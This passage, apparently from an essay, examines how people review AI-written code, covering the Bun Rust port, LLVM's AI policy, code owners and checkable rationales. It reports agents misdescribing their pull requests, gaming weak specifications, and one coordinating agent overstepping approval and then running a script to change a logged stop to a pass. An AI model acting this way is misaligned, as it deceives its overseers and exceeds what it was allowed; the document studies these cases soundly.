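Nobody could have read it in 11 days, which is only 264 hours. At 200 lines an hour, the 535,496 lines of the Zig original alone would take about 2,680 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks, and the new lines would take another 5,000 hours or so.

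Sumner concentrated on the rules for the translation. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions in a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both files, and Sumner read them too. He then tried the process on three files before starting the rest.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each translated file. According to Sumner, such reviewers saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and were told to find out why the code was wrong. When he noticed a recurring mistake, such as Claude putting empty functions in place of ones that wouldn't compile, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand.

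The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which didn't need translating because it is in TypeScript. It makes more than a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the pull request once they all passed on every supported platform. He reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests. Critics quoted by Techzine say some tests had changed to suit the Rust version, which could be true even if none were skipped or deleted.

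Sumner also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original. Some projects expect authors to understand every change they submit, but Sumner, the author of this one, had read only part of it.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. The full test suite had passed before the merge, so it had evidently missed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. Here is one of them in shortened form:

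```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. But Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the version users receive, along with everything inside it, so the program stopped adding the file. A reader comparing the two lines could easily approve the translation.

Careful reading might have caught another of the faults. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and the translation set the block size to 64 instead of the original 2,048. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A comment beside the 64 described it as a temporary stand-in.

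Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to verify a million unreviewed lines. He is hardly neutral, since he had criticised Bun's code for years, but the 19 faults support his point. His objection applies less to memory errors, because Rust's compiler catches many that the tests missed. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

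The port has been seriously tested in use. Sumner says Claude Code has used it since June 17, and Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program.

Sumner's best argument about understanding is that the port kept Bun's architecture and often its function names and comments. "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code," he writes. That is plausible for most of the code, and it means the team could keep its knowledge of the system without reading a million lines. The `debug_assert!` fault shows where that knowledge can mislead. The benefit may also be temporary, since the team plans to gradually rewrite the code in more natural Rust, which will look less like the Zig version people knew.

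People may have more trouble keeping up with the pull requests that followed the port. Bun had 1,277 open pull requests from its bot on July 9 and 2,475 by July 27, according to Lockwood (2026) in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. In mid-August, with the first stable Rust release still delayed, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 from all sources. He quotes Sumner as saying that most now "come from Claude prompting Claude". The port may not have caused this growth, but limiting the size of each change wouldn't stop it, and thousands of small pull requests can still be too many for a team to read.

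### Small changes and large decisions

Another objection to size limits is that a series of small changes can hide one large design decision. Suppose an agent moves payment retries into the background. It first gives each charge an ID, then saves failed payments in a queue, then adds a job that retries them, then switches the job on and removes the old loop. Each pull request has fewer than 50 lines and matches its title.

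After the last pull request, customers see "order received" before the bank has paid. That might be a good decision, but the agent never submits it for approval in a single diff. The reviewer of the last pull request could still object, but by then the agent has built nearly everything.

Splitting also leaves most of the possible interactions between edits in place. If an agent divides 40 changed functions among ten pull requests of four, each pull request contains six pairs of functions, or 60 in all. In the other 720 pairs, the two functions are in different pull requests, perhaps with different reviewers.

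One answer is to have people approve a plan first and then review an ordered series of changes under it:

```text
Plan: retry failed payments in the background

Decision: show "order received" before the bank has paid.
Rejected: keep the customer waiting during the retries.

1. Give every charge an ID, so the bank can recognise a repeat.
2. Save failed payments in a queue.
3. Add a job that retries them, switched off.
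4. Switch the job on and remove the old loop.
```

Programmers call such a series a stack. Each pull request builds on the one before it, and the reviewer sees only the lines that the current step adds or deletes. The order also keeps the system safe between steps, because charges get their IDs first and the bank can recognise repeats by the time the background job starts. A reviewer who finds the job in step 3 can look at the plan to see what it is for.

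Dao and colleagues provide some indirect support for plans. They found that agents were more likely to abandon a large pull request that changed many files after criticism if it had no plan. But they identified plans by searching for words such as "plan:" and "steps:", so an agent could have written the plan after the code. The result is also about whether agents finished the work, so it doesn't show whether people understood it.

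Pomona offers little evidence on this question. Five of its merged pull requests added follow-up jobs to the backlog, recording the remaining steps. But the P3 category, for valuable work that needs a planned split, went untouched for the whole three months because there were always easier jobs. One of the engineers surveyed pointed out that some problems need large-scale restructuring, which seemed beyond Pomona's abilities. Williams and colleagues leave the question of how agents can reliably divide large tasks without human help to future research.

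A stack also has drawbacks. If a reviewer asks for a different kind of ID in step 1, the agent may have to redo the later steps, and anyone who has already approved those steps must review them again. If the work stops after step 3, the codebase keeps a job that nobody uses. Sumner rejected a gradual port partly because it would have added temporary code that the team could only hope to delete later. Someone also has to check the finished system for implementation drift, which can build up over the steps even if no single diff looks wrong.

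## Human authorship rules at LLVM and for critical code

LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers, expects contributors to understand a change before they ask for a review. Even a ten-line pull request can waste a reviewer's time if the contributor can't explain it. The project has good reason to be careful, because a compiler fault can break correct programs built with it.

LLVM adopted the rule because it received more and more "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind coding agents.)

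LLVM lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything a model generates before asking others to review it. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. Contributors must also label work that contains a lot of generated content, for instance with a line beginning `Assisted-by:` in the commit message. The same rules cover design proposals, bug reports and review comments. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

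*[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* would require contributors to review their own work and answer questions about it. They should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". This duty replaced the vague idea of "owning" a contribution, which appeared in an earlier draft that drew on a policy from Fedora, a Linux distribution. The proposer wasn't trying to keep AI out. In an informal show of hands at a developer meeting, most people wanted to use LLMs in their work.

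### Contributions that cost more than they give

The policy is meant to protect maintainers' time. If a maintainer could fix a bug in one hour but needs two to review an agent's fix, the project loses an hour by accepting the help. LLVM calls such contributions "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Under what LLVM calls its golden rule, the project should gain more from a change than it loses in reviewers' hours.

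Maintainers used to review many changes that failed this test because someone who had made the effort to write a change might stay with the project, and the two hours partly helped train a possible future maintainer. An agent can now produce a change in minutes, so submitting one is much weaker evidence of interest. If the contributor also passes every comment back to the agent, nobody learns from the review.

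The policy is strictest about the easy, non-urgent problems that LLVM labels "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn the codebase by fixing them. Nobody may use AI tools on these, not even an experienced contributor. An agent could probably fix many of them quickly, so the project is giving up some speed to keep people learning.

The golden rule is hard to apply consistently. The LLVM project acknowledges that nobody can judge a contribution's size, complexity and usefulness objectively, and leaves the decision to maintainers. A tired maintainer could easily turn away a confused newcomer who would have learned a lot from a patient review.

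### One contribution under the policy

Suppose a newcomer asks an agent to find a way to make compiled programs faster. The agent notices that doubling a number and then halving it gives back the original number, so it has the compiler skip both steps:

```text
Before:  y = x * 2
         z = y / 2

After:   z = x
```

(The contribution is invented, and LLVM already handles this case correctly.) The agent's tests use 5 and 40, and both pass. But an unsigned 8-bit number has room only for values up to 255, and larger results wrap around and start again from zero. If `x` is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 400 − 256 = 144, and half of that is 72. With the agent's change, the program would get 200 instead. The compiler may skip the doubling and halving only when the doubled number is guaranteed to fit.

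The newcomer could break the policy at several points:

| Stage | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | An ordinary bug or a new idea | Using AI on a "good first issue" |
| Submitting the change | The newcomer reads the code, then submits it | The agent submits it without approval |
| Disclosing the tool | An `Assisted-by:` line | No mention of the agent |
| Answering questions | Explaining when skipping the steps is safe | "I don't know, an LLM did it" |

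A maintainer asks what happens when `x` is 200, and the newcomer doesn't know. The maintainer can paste a standard reply to ask why the change is worth reviewing, and can add an `extractive` label to help other reviewers prioritize their time. The newcomer can still make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. If the newcomer doesn't, the maintainer asks the moderators to lock the conversation.

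The newcomer could also forward the question to a model and post its answer. A participant in the discussion of the draft assumed the policy was meant to rule this out, since it wastes even more of the reviewer's time than admitting ignorance. But a maintainer may be unable to tell a model's explanation from the newcomer's own. A newcomer might also read every line and still miss the problem with large numbers, without breaking any rules.

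A proof can be more reliable than an explanation. LLVM gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. For the faulty change, Alive2 should find an input, such as 200, that gives the wrong result. Once the newcomer had corrected the change, the maintainer could accept the proof without trusting the newcomer or the agent. The maintainer would still have to decide whether the optimisation is worth having, and somebody would have to maintain it.

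### What reviewers say about authors

Two studies from 2026 suggest that LLVM's problem is common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee asked an author about a choice and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

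Survey respondents were less negative than interviewees in other respects. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated the same mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. The interviewees were senior developers, most with especially heavy review loads, so they may see more of the worst cases. About 9% of the people who received the survey responded, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

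Pull request descriptions had improved, too. Only 20% of respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context more often than before, and 47% said less often. An agent can write a good description whether or not the author understands the code, which may explain why descriptions got better while authors got worse at explaining their changes. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write descriptions themselves, though a maintainer can't easily check whether they did.

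Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. They found that reviewers cared most about how a newcomer behaved during the review:

| Sign of a credible newcomer | Rated highly or extremely influential |
|---|---|
| Responds professionally to first comments | 82.4% |
| Gives real evidence of testing | 81.2% |
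| Has an active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Says they intend to keep contributing | 21.3% |

If respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and had no interest in the project, 55.6% would want the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed the change. Only 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. This is close to LLVM's approach.

Respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written changes on trust. If a refactor (a change meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour) passed its tests, 52.3% would probably accept it without asking for more explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7% if an AI did. The real effect of AI authorship may be smaller than this difference, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

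Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but nobody has explained, tested or taken responsibility for it. One respondent thought it unfair to save an author ten minutes if it took the reviewer an extra hour. Many said they put more effort into reviews when they could see that the author had made an effort.

Both studies support moving some of this work back to authors. Newman and colleagues asked which of 14 strategies had helped most, not counting AI review tools. The most common choice was having authors review their own changes before submitting them, which 27% of respondents placed among the two most helpful. But neither study measured whether authors who do this understand their changes better or whether fewer faults get through.

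The added burden can fall on people who did nothing wrong. A third of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would hold suspected AI-assisted newcomers to a stricter standard than established contributors. The researchers also cite a study of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors, some of whom may have written every line themselves, had about 18% fewer changes merged than would otherwise have been expected.

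### Stricter and looser rules

Formal rules on AI are still unusual in open source. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. LLVM allows AI-assisted contributions but requires human involvement and disclosure. Of the 118 policies in the survey, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

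Some projects ban generated code because of concerns about its quality, its origins or who would be accountable for it. Under a ban, maintainers don't have to judge whether a contributor understands a change. A ban is also a stricter approach to copyright than LLVM's policy. LLVM makes contributors responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their work, but someone who gets 50 lines from a model usually has no practical way to know whether it copied them.

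A ban rejects good work along with bad. It would exclude the newcomer's corrected optimisation even with a valid proof. It is also hard to enforce against someone who doesn't admit to using AI, so it may mostly deter honest contributors.

A rule that requires disclosure but not understanding is much weaker. The maintainer would know from the label on the newcomer's change to look out for mistakes AI tends to make, but wouldn't learn from it what happens when `x` is 200. In Newman and colleagues' survey, only 10% of respondents put information about how a change was made, including any AI use and how well the author understood it, among the two most helpful strategies. The figure was 26% for information about the author's intent. One interviewee said disclosure completely changed how they read a pull request, but another didn't find it useful.

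Rahman and colleagues also think disclosure is too weak on its own. They suggest recording what the AI generated, what a person revised, what tests someone ran, which assumptions remain open, and who will maintain the code. This record would be more useful than a label, but an AI agent could fill in most of it.

LLVM's policy leaves some room for automation. When the policy was being discussed, one participant wanted a formal way to exempt AI tools that do small, repetitive maintenance jobs. Others replied that the problem was reviewers struggling with too many poorly understood contributions, rather than a lack of bots, and that the project could make exceptions later. It has since made one for a bot that helps maintain files used to build the software.

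### Deciding which code is critical

One participant in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* pointed out that companies can dismiss employees who misuse AI, while an open-source project has to deal with the general public. A company also knows who works on its code and, once it has decided which parts are most important, can put named people in charge of them.

Three questions are useful here:

- How much other code depends on the component, directly or indirectly?
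- Can the company undo the damage if it fails?
- Does it control who can see or do something?

Here is how they might apply to parts of an online shop:

| Component | Other modules that depend on it | Damage from a failure | Controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales chart | 0 | Redraw the chart | No |
| Payment retries | 3 | Refund customers, though some may leave | No |
| Login | 40 | Thieves may keep the data they copied | Yes |
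| Deletion of old records | 0 | Lost records, unless there is a backup | No |

The number of components that depend on a module is a poor guide to how much harm it can do today. It mostly shows how hard the module would be to change later. Nothing depends on the sales chart or the deletion job, so bad code in either can't easily spread. Letting agents work with little review would be reasonable for the chart, but one mistake in the deletion job could erase years of orders.

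Indirect dependents matter as well. For example, a date library that only the login module uses has one direct dependent, but a fault in it could affect the 40 modules that rely on login.

Reviewers' judgements suggest that the kind of code matters more than whether AI wrote it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 86.2% of reviewers would probably accept a human's low-risk clean-up without further explanation, but only 8.4% would do the same for a human's change to security-sensitive code. For AI-written changes, the figures were 73.6% and 5.4%. A company that imposed extra checks only on AI-written changes would therefore miss a lot of human-written code that reviewers also consider risky.

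### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon had several outages on its retail site in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Proceed with caution*, and published its own statement calling reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. People often cite the rule as an example of how companies are responding to AI-written code, but there is no confirmation that it existed.

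There is more evidence, though second-hand, that Amazon tightened the rules for its most important systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. These reports and Amazon's denial could both be true, since the company chose these systems for their importance, apparently regardless of who or what wrote the code.

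Amazon also disputes accounts of what caused the outages, including the claim, repeated by O'Reilly, that AI-assisted code was behind two of them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times saw an early draft of an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone removed that reference before the staff meeting about the outages.

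If Amazon is right, requiring people to write critical code themselves wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the person in charge was relying on false information.

### How code owners enforce a rule

GitHub lets a team name the owners of each part of a codebase in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. The shop's file might look like this:

```text
*                  @shop-team
/payments/         @payment-owners
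/login/            @security-owners
/delete-records/   @data-owners
/CODEOWNERS        @security-owners
```

When a pull request changes a file in the payments folder, GitHub asks the payment owners to review it. If the team also requires their approval, nobody can merge the change until one of them approves. The last line protects the CODEOWNERS file itself, because otherwise an agent could remove the payment owners in one pull request and change the payment code in the next.

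Some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted similar rules. Of 171 usable suggestions for team rules, 26 involved sending sensitive changes to the right person, such as having a specialist check any AI-written change to permissions. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar division of work, in which Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review code where their subject expertise matters.

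GitHub matches owners to folders and file names, regardless of what the code does. If an agent copies the payment rules into the orders folder, GitHub won't notify the payment owners. Owners can also become a bottleneck. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment, and a busy code owner could do the same.

### Authors forget and leave

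A person can write or approve code without understanding it. Suppose Ana typed a 47-second limit from an old settings file into the payment code, and Ben, a code owner, approved it in 20 seconds. Chloe has never edited the file, but she once traced a failed payment to the bank's 50-second limit. Ana satisfies a rule that people must write critical code and Ben satisfies a rule that an owner must approve it, but only Chloe knows what would happen if someone raised the limit to 60 seconds.

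LLVM avoids part of this problem by treating whoever takes responsibility for a contribution as its author, even if a model wrote every line. Maintainers can then ask that person questions. A rule that people must type critical code by hand is easier to state, but it depends on the assumption that people keep understanding code they wrote.

Writing code does seem to help at first. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found more errors in code they had written by hand, partly because they remembered the original lines. Such memories fade, so after two years Ana may know little more about her code than a colleague reading it for the first time.

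People also change jobs. If 15% of a company's engineers leave each year, regardless of tenure, about 44% of those who wrote today's code will still be there in five years (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). A critical component with a single author will more likely than not lose that person in that time. Naur's compiler lost its design after its original developers stopped working on it.

I think it matters more who has worked with the code recently than who wrote it. Fixing code, reviewing changes to it and answering questions about it all give people reasons to keep their knowledge up to date. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was reluctant to automate it for that reason. Among survey respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for this purpose and 38% disagreed.

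AI may also lead people to consult the author less often. Anthropic says its engineers used to ask the person who wrote the code, but now ask Claude first. This means fewer interruptions for the author, and it still works after the author has left. But Claude can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, and written sources can mislead an AI tool, as Amazon's outdated wiki did. The author also has fewer occasions to think about the code again.

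A company can reduce these risks by naming at least two owners for each critical component and making sure both regularly work on it. Newman and colleagues suggest measuring how many people are familiar with each part of a codebase to find where a team is close to losing its understanding. Edit history is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it would count Ana and miss Chloe.

LLVM can't count on its contributors to stay. Rahman and colleagues cite research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but made less than 2% of the commits. A newcomer who explains an optimisation well during review may never return, leaving the maintainers to understand it without help. The ban on using AI for good first issues may therefore do more for LLVM's future than the rule on answering questions, if some of the people who learn from those issues become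 maintainers.

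## Checkable reasons for changes made by coding agents

LLVM's maintainers can question a contributor during a review. An agent's session may be over by then, and whatever the agent tried, measured or rejected is lost unless someone records it. Most archived change records in the specification study described what changed but not why. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) argues that reconstructing the problem behind a large agent-written change takes the most effort in reviewing it, because the final diff preserves only one outcome of a long process.

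A design rationale records the reasons for a design choice, including the rejected alternatives. An agent can write a plausible one in seconds, so a rationale is of little use unless someone can check it.

### Rewriting a vague explanation

Suppose an agent changes how the payment system connects to the bank and writes "improves performance and robustness" as the pull request description. Nobody could show that this is false, because it gives no figure and almost any change makes something a little faster or safer.

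A checkable reason states a definite claim, names the evidence for it, and specifies what result would show it to be false. Here is an invented record for the same change:

```text
Decision   Keep the connection to the bank open between attempts.
Rejected   Open a new connection for each attempt. Simpler, and the
           bank's idle limit would not matter, but slower.
Claim      The median attempt takes at least 100 ms less.
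Measured   310 ms before, 120 ms after (1,000 attempts each, on the
           bank's test server).
Repeat     python bench/attempts.py --runs 1000 --compare main
False if   The repeat shows a saving of less than 100 ms.
Review if  The bank changes its 50-second limit on idle sessions.
```

The word "robustness" is gone because the agent had no evidence for it. If anything, payments are now more fragile, because waiting longer than 50 seconds would leave the system with a dead connection. The record also shows that the 47-second maximum matters only because the system keeps the connection open, so a team that went back to the rejected option could safely raise the limit.

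*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) adapts the architecture decision record, a short document about one design decision, which Michael Nygard described in a 2011 blog post. In the adapted version, an agent interviews the user and then records one decision, the discarded alternatives, the consequences, and an observable event that should prompt the team to revisit the decision.

A reviewer can ask three questions about a record like this, and they are not equally easy to answer:

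| Question | How to test it | Can a reviewer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description match the diff? | Compare it with the changed lines | Yes |
| Does the evidence support the choice? | Repeat the measurement, including for the rejected option | Yes, if the record makes it repeatable |
| Did the stated reason produce the choice? | Look at what the agent did before choosing | Only partly |

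### Whether the description matches the diff

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. A program scored each description from 0 to 1 based on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the types of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. For example, a description that mentioned new tests lost points if the diff contained no test files.

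The program flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as seriously inconsistent. The share ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

These percentages are rough. When the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, about three-quarters of the program's flags were right, but it had found only 55% of the serious mismatches. The program also can't detect a wrong detail. If an agent wrote "raise the maximum wait to 60 seconds" but set it to 90, the description could still get a perfect score.

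Two of the researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions into eight categories. Three categories accounted for 86% of them (the examples are mostly invented):

| Mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom changes, which the agent never made | 45.4% | "Adds tests for lost replies", with no tests in the diff |
| Understated scope, with significant changes left out | 22.0% | "Fixes a typo", when the diff also changes the retry limit |
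| Placeholder or incomplete text | 18.8% | "I'm starting to work on it" |

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Merged pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours if flagged and 16.0 hours if not. Both associations remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. They conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust.

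Abandoned work probably explains a good part of the difference in acceptance. Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only about eight of those. The researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which suggests that many of these were unfinished drafts. A maintainer would reject an empty pull request however accurate its description was. Excluding Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and a little over 82% for the others.

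Gong and colleagues also estimate that each mismatch wastes around 40 hours, but this figure measures how much longer flagged pull requests waited, not how much more work they took. They received fewer reviews and comments than the others.

Agents seem to describe their code changes about as accurately as people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' messages for individual commits matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their diffs.

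Similarity is a weak test of accuracy because two texts can be about the same thing and still contradict each other. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as an alternative to their own program. It flagged 60% of pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right.

### Whether the evidence supports the choice

A description can match the diff exactly without giving any reason to believe the change was a good idea. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) examined 1,343 pull requests in which agents claimed to make software run faster. The agent offered only reasoning in 500 of them and no evidence at all in another 269, together 57% of the total. It pointed to a test in 347 cases, a benchmark in 221 and a profile (a record of where a program spends its time) in six. An ordinary test can show that a program still works, but not that it got faster. Fewer than a third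 of the pull requests gave the size of the improvement.

The researchers then measured 82 of these changes themselves. They checked whether the program was faster and whether the claimed mechanism, such as less copying of data in memory, was really there:

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed mechanism present | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Claimed mechanism absent | 4 | 25 | 19 |

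Only 32 of the 82 changes made the program clearly faster, and 22 made it slower. The 82 may not be typical of all 1,343, since many claims don't involve a mechanism measurable this way. But in the table, the program usually ran faster where the mechanism was present, so a reviewer can learn a lot from a specific claim.

Four changes worked even though the stated mechanism was absent. The team would want to keep these changes, but their explanations would mislead anyone who later relied on them. An engineer who believed that a new cache had sped up the order page might add the same cache to ten other pages and gain nothing.

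*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found benchmark evidence in 46.1% of agents' performance pull requests and 57.2% of people's. By the second quarter of 2026, both shares were around 60%. Only 16.5% of pull requests in the first study cited a benchmark, so the two studies evidently selected or classified pull requests differently. Reported benchmark results can also be wrong, and only repeating the benchmarks would reveal that.

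In the payment record, the old code on `main` opens a new connection for each attempt, so the command compares the decision with the rejected option as well. The reviewer still has to read `bench/attempts.py`, because the agent probably wrote it and may have made the comparison unfair by accident. Reading and running a short benchmark might take 15 minutes, which is a lot for a ten-line change. It therefore makes sense to ask for a full record only when the choice is hard to reverse or the benefit isn't obvious.

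*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) suggests that agents submit security fixes with a short rationale and evidence that they ran the tests. The study found that reviewers were often unsure why an agent had chosen a design or whether it had tested the change enough.

### Whether the stated reason produced the choice

The agent in the payment example may have kept the connection open because it copied a pattern from another file. It could then have run the benchmark, seen a good result and written the same record. The description would match the diff and the measurement would support the choice, but the agent would not have made that choice for the stated reason.

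This often doesn't matter for the decision, since the customer gets the faster payment either way. It matters more if the team uses the reason to predict what the agent will do next. An agent that really compares speeds might choose differently for another bank, while one that copies patterns would probably make the same choice again.

A reviewer can sometimes use the log to disprove a stated reason. If the agent finished the code before it measured anything, the measurement can't have led to the choice. Measuring first is only weak evidence for the stated reason, because the agent might have ignored the result. A better test is to rerun the agent with the measurements altered so that the rejected option looks faster, and see whether it switches. But that takes several extra runs, and it shows only how the agent tends to choose, not why it made this particular choice.

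A log used this way must also be accurate. Abdo and Brom examined logs from a Claude Code workflow in which the user approves each stage, from the decision record through to the task list. One agent coordinates the work and hands each task to another agent, along with a list of files that agent may change. After each group of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. It is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

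The two researchers designed the workflow they studied, were its only users, and ran all nine features in the study, one of which was the paper itself. Claude Code analysed logs it had written and helped write the paper. No second person checked the classifications, and the study did not include a comparison with work done without the controls. The results are therefore best treated as a set of documented incidents.

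The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in four of those cases. Six of the 11 came from software that synchronised the folder with cloud storage. When the researchers read the other entries, they found more undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as clean.

In one incident, the agent asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones, and took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The researchers later objected and ordered it to restore the original figures.

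The restoration triggered the check, and the agent logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The original entry remained only because the script targeted the wrong row.

Abdo and Brom could reconstruct these events because they also had the conversation and the file history. Anyone with only the agent's log could not have checked its statement that the user had agreed to the new figures. The researchers suggest that ordinary software, outside the model's control, should run the checks and enforce the stops, though they haven't tested this.

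The study also provides some of the few measurements of how many tokens it takes to review such records. The reviewing agent produced 111 reports on 20 documents and used at least 11.7 million tokens, or about 106,000 per report. Reviews of decision records used only about 24,000 tokens each. In three projects, half of the reviewing agent's tokens went to repeat reviews of documents whose previous review had found no serious problem, although 6 of those 30 repeat reviews did find one.

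The reviewing agent reported a serious problem in 15 of the 20 documents on its first reading. Its most common complaints were technical claims without proof, subjective criteria for success, and checks that nobody could run as written. An explanation such as "Improves performance and robustness" would fail for much the same reasons. Nobody confirmed how many of the complaints were justified. The token counts also don't include the time people spent reading and approving the documents.

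### Proving that an empty list is in order

A machine-checked proof is the strictest kind of checkable reason. Someone writes a formal specification, which states in logic what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, not just those a benchmark would test. A program called a proof checker verifies each step, and anyone can repeat the check.

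But the proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose a team asks for a sorting function and specifies that each item in the result must be no larger than the next. An agent could submit this:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no items out of order, so the function meets the specification and the proof is valid. The team has to add further conditions to rule out useless answers. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, these results would still pass:

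| What the specification requires | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | `[]` |
| In order, with the same number of items | `[0, 0, 0]` |
| In order, with the same set of values | `[1, 3]` |
| In order, with each value as many times as in the input | None |

Only `[1, 3, 3]` meets the last specification. That specification still doesn't limit how long the function may take or indicate why the program needs a sorted list.

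Weak specifications are common enough to matter. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and had AI models write code and proofs for many of them. Many of the specifications were translated from other languages, and in a random sample of these, the researchers found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In a separate sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

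*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a weak specification written by a model. The function was supposed to switch the case of each letter, but the specification covered only lowercase letters and required only that each become some capital letter. A function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have satisfied it. The proof checker accepted this specification, and also accepted one that required nothing.

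A team can look for such gaps by deliberately adding faults to the code and counting how many the checker rejects. In this example, the weak specification scored 0.36 out of 1 and an exact one scored 0.94. Somebody still has to read the specification to find out which condition is missing.

Having an agent derive the specification from the code is also risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when the code was wrong, models could write a specification that was too weak or that followed the faulty code, so the code passed, and better prompting didn't fully solve this. For instance, an agent that read the payment loop might write a specification that allows up to ten charges per order when the team wanted at most one.

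Proofs have remained rare in ordinary software because formal specifications take effort to write, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). Models have made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. In experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of the 2025 models solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, usually within five attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but most of these tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

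### Verified results that people don't yet understand

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with a large number of machine-checked proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

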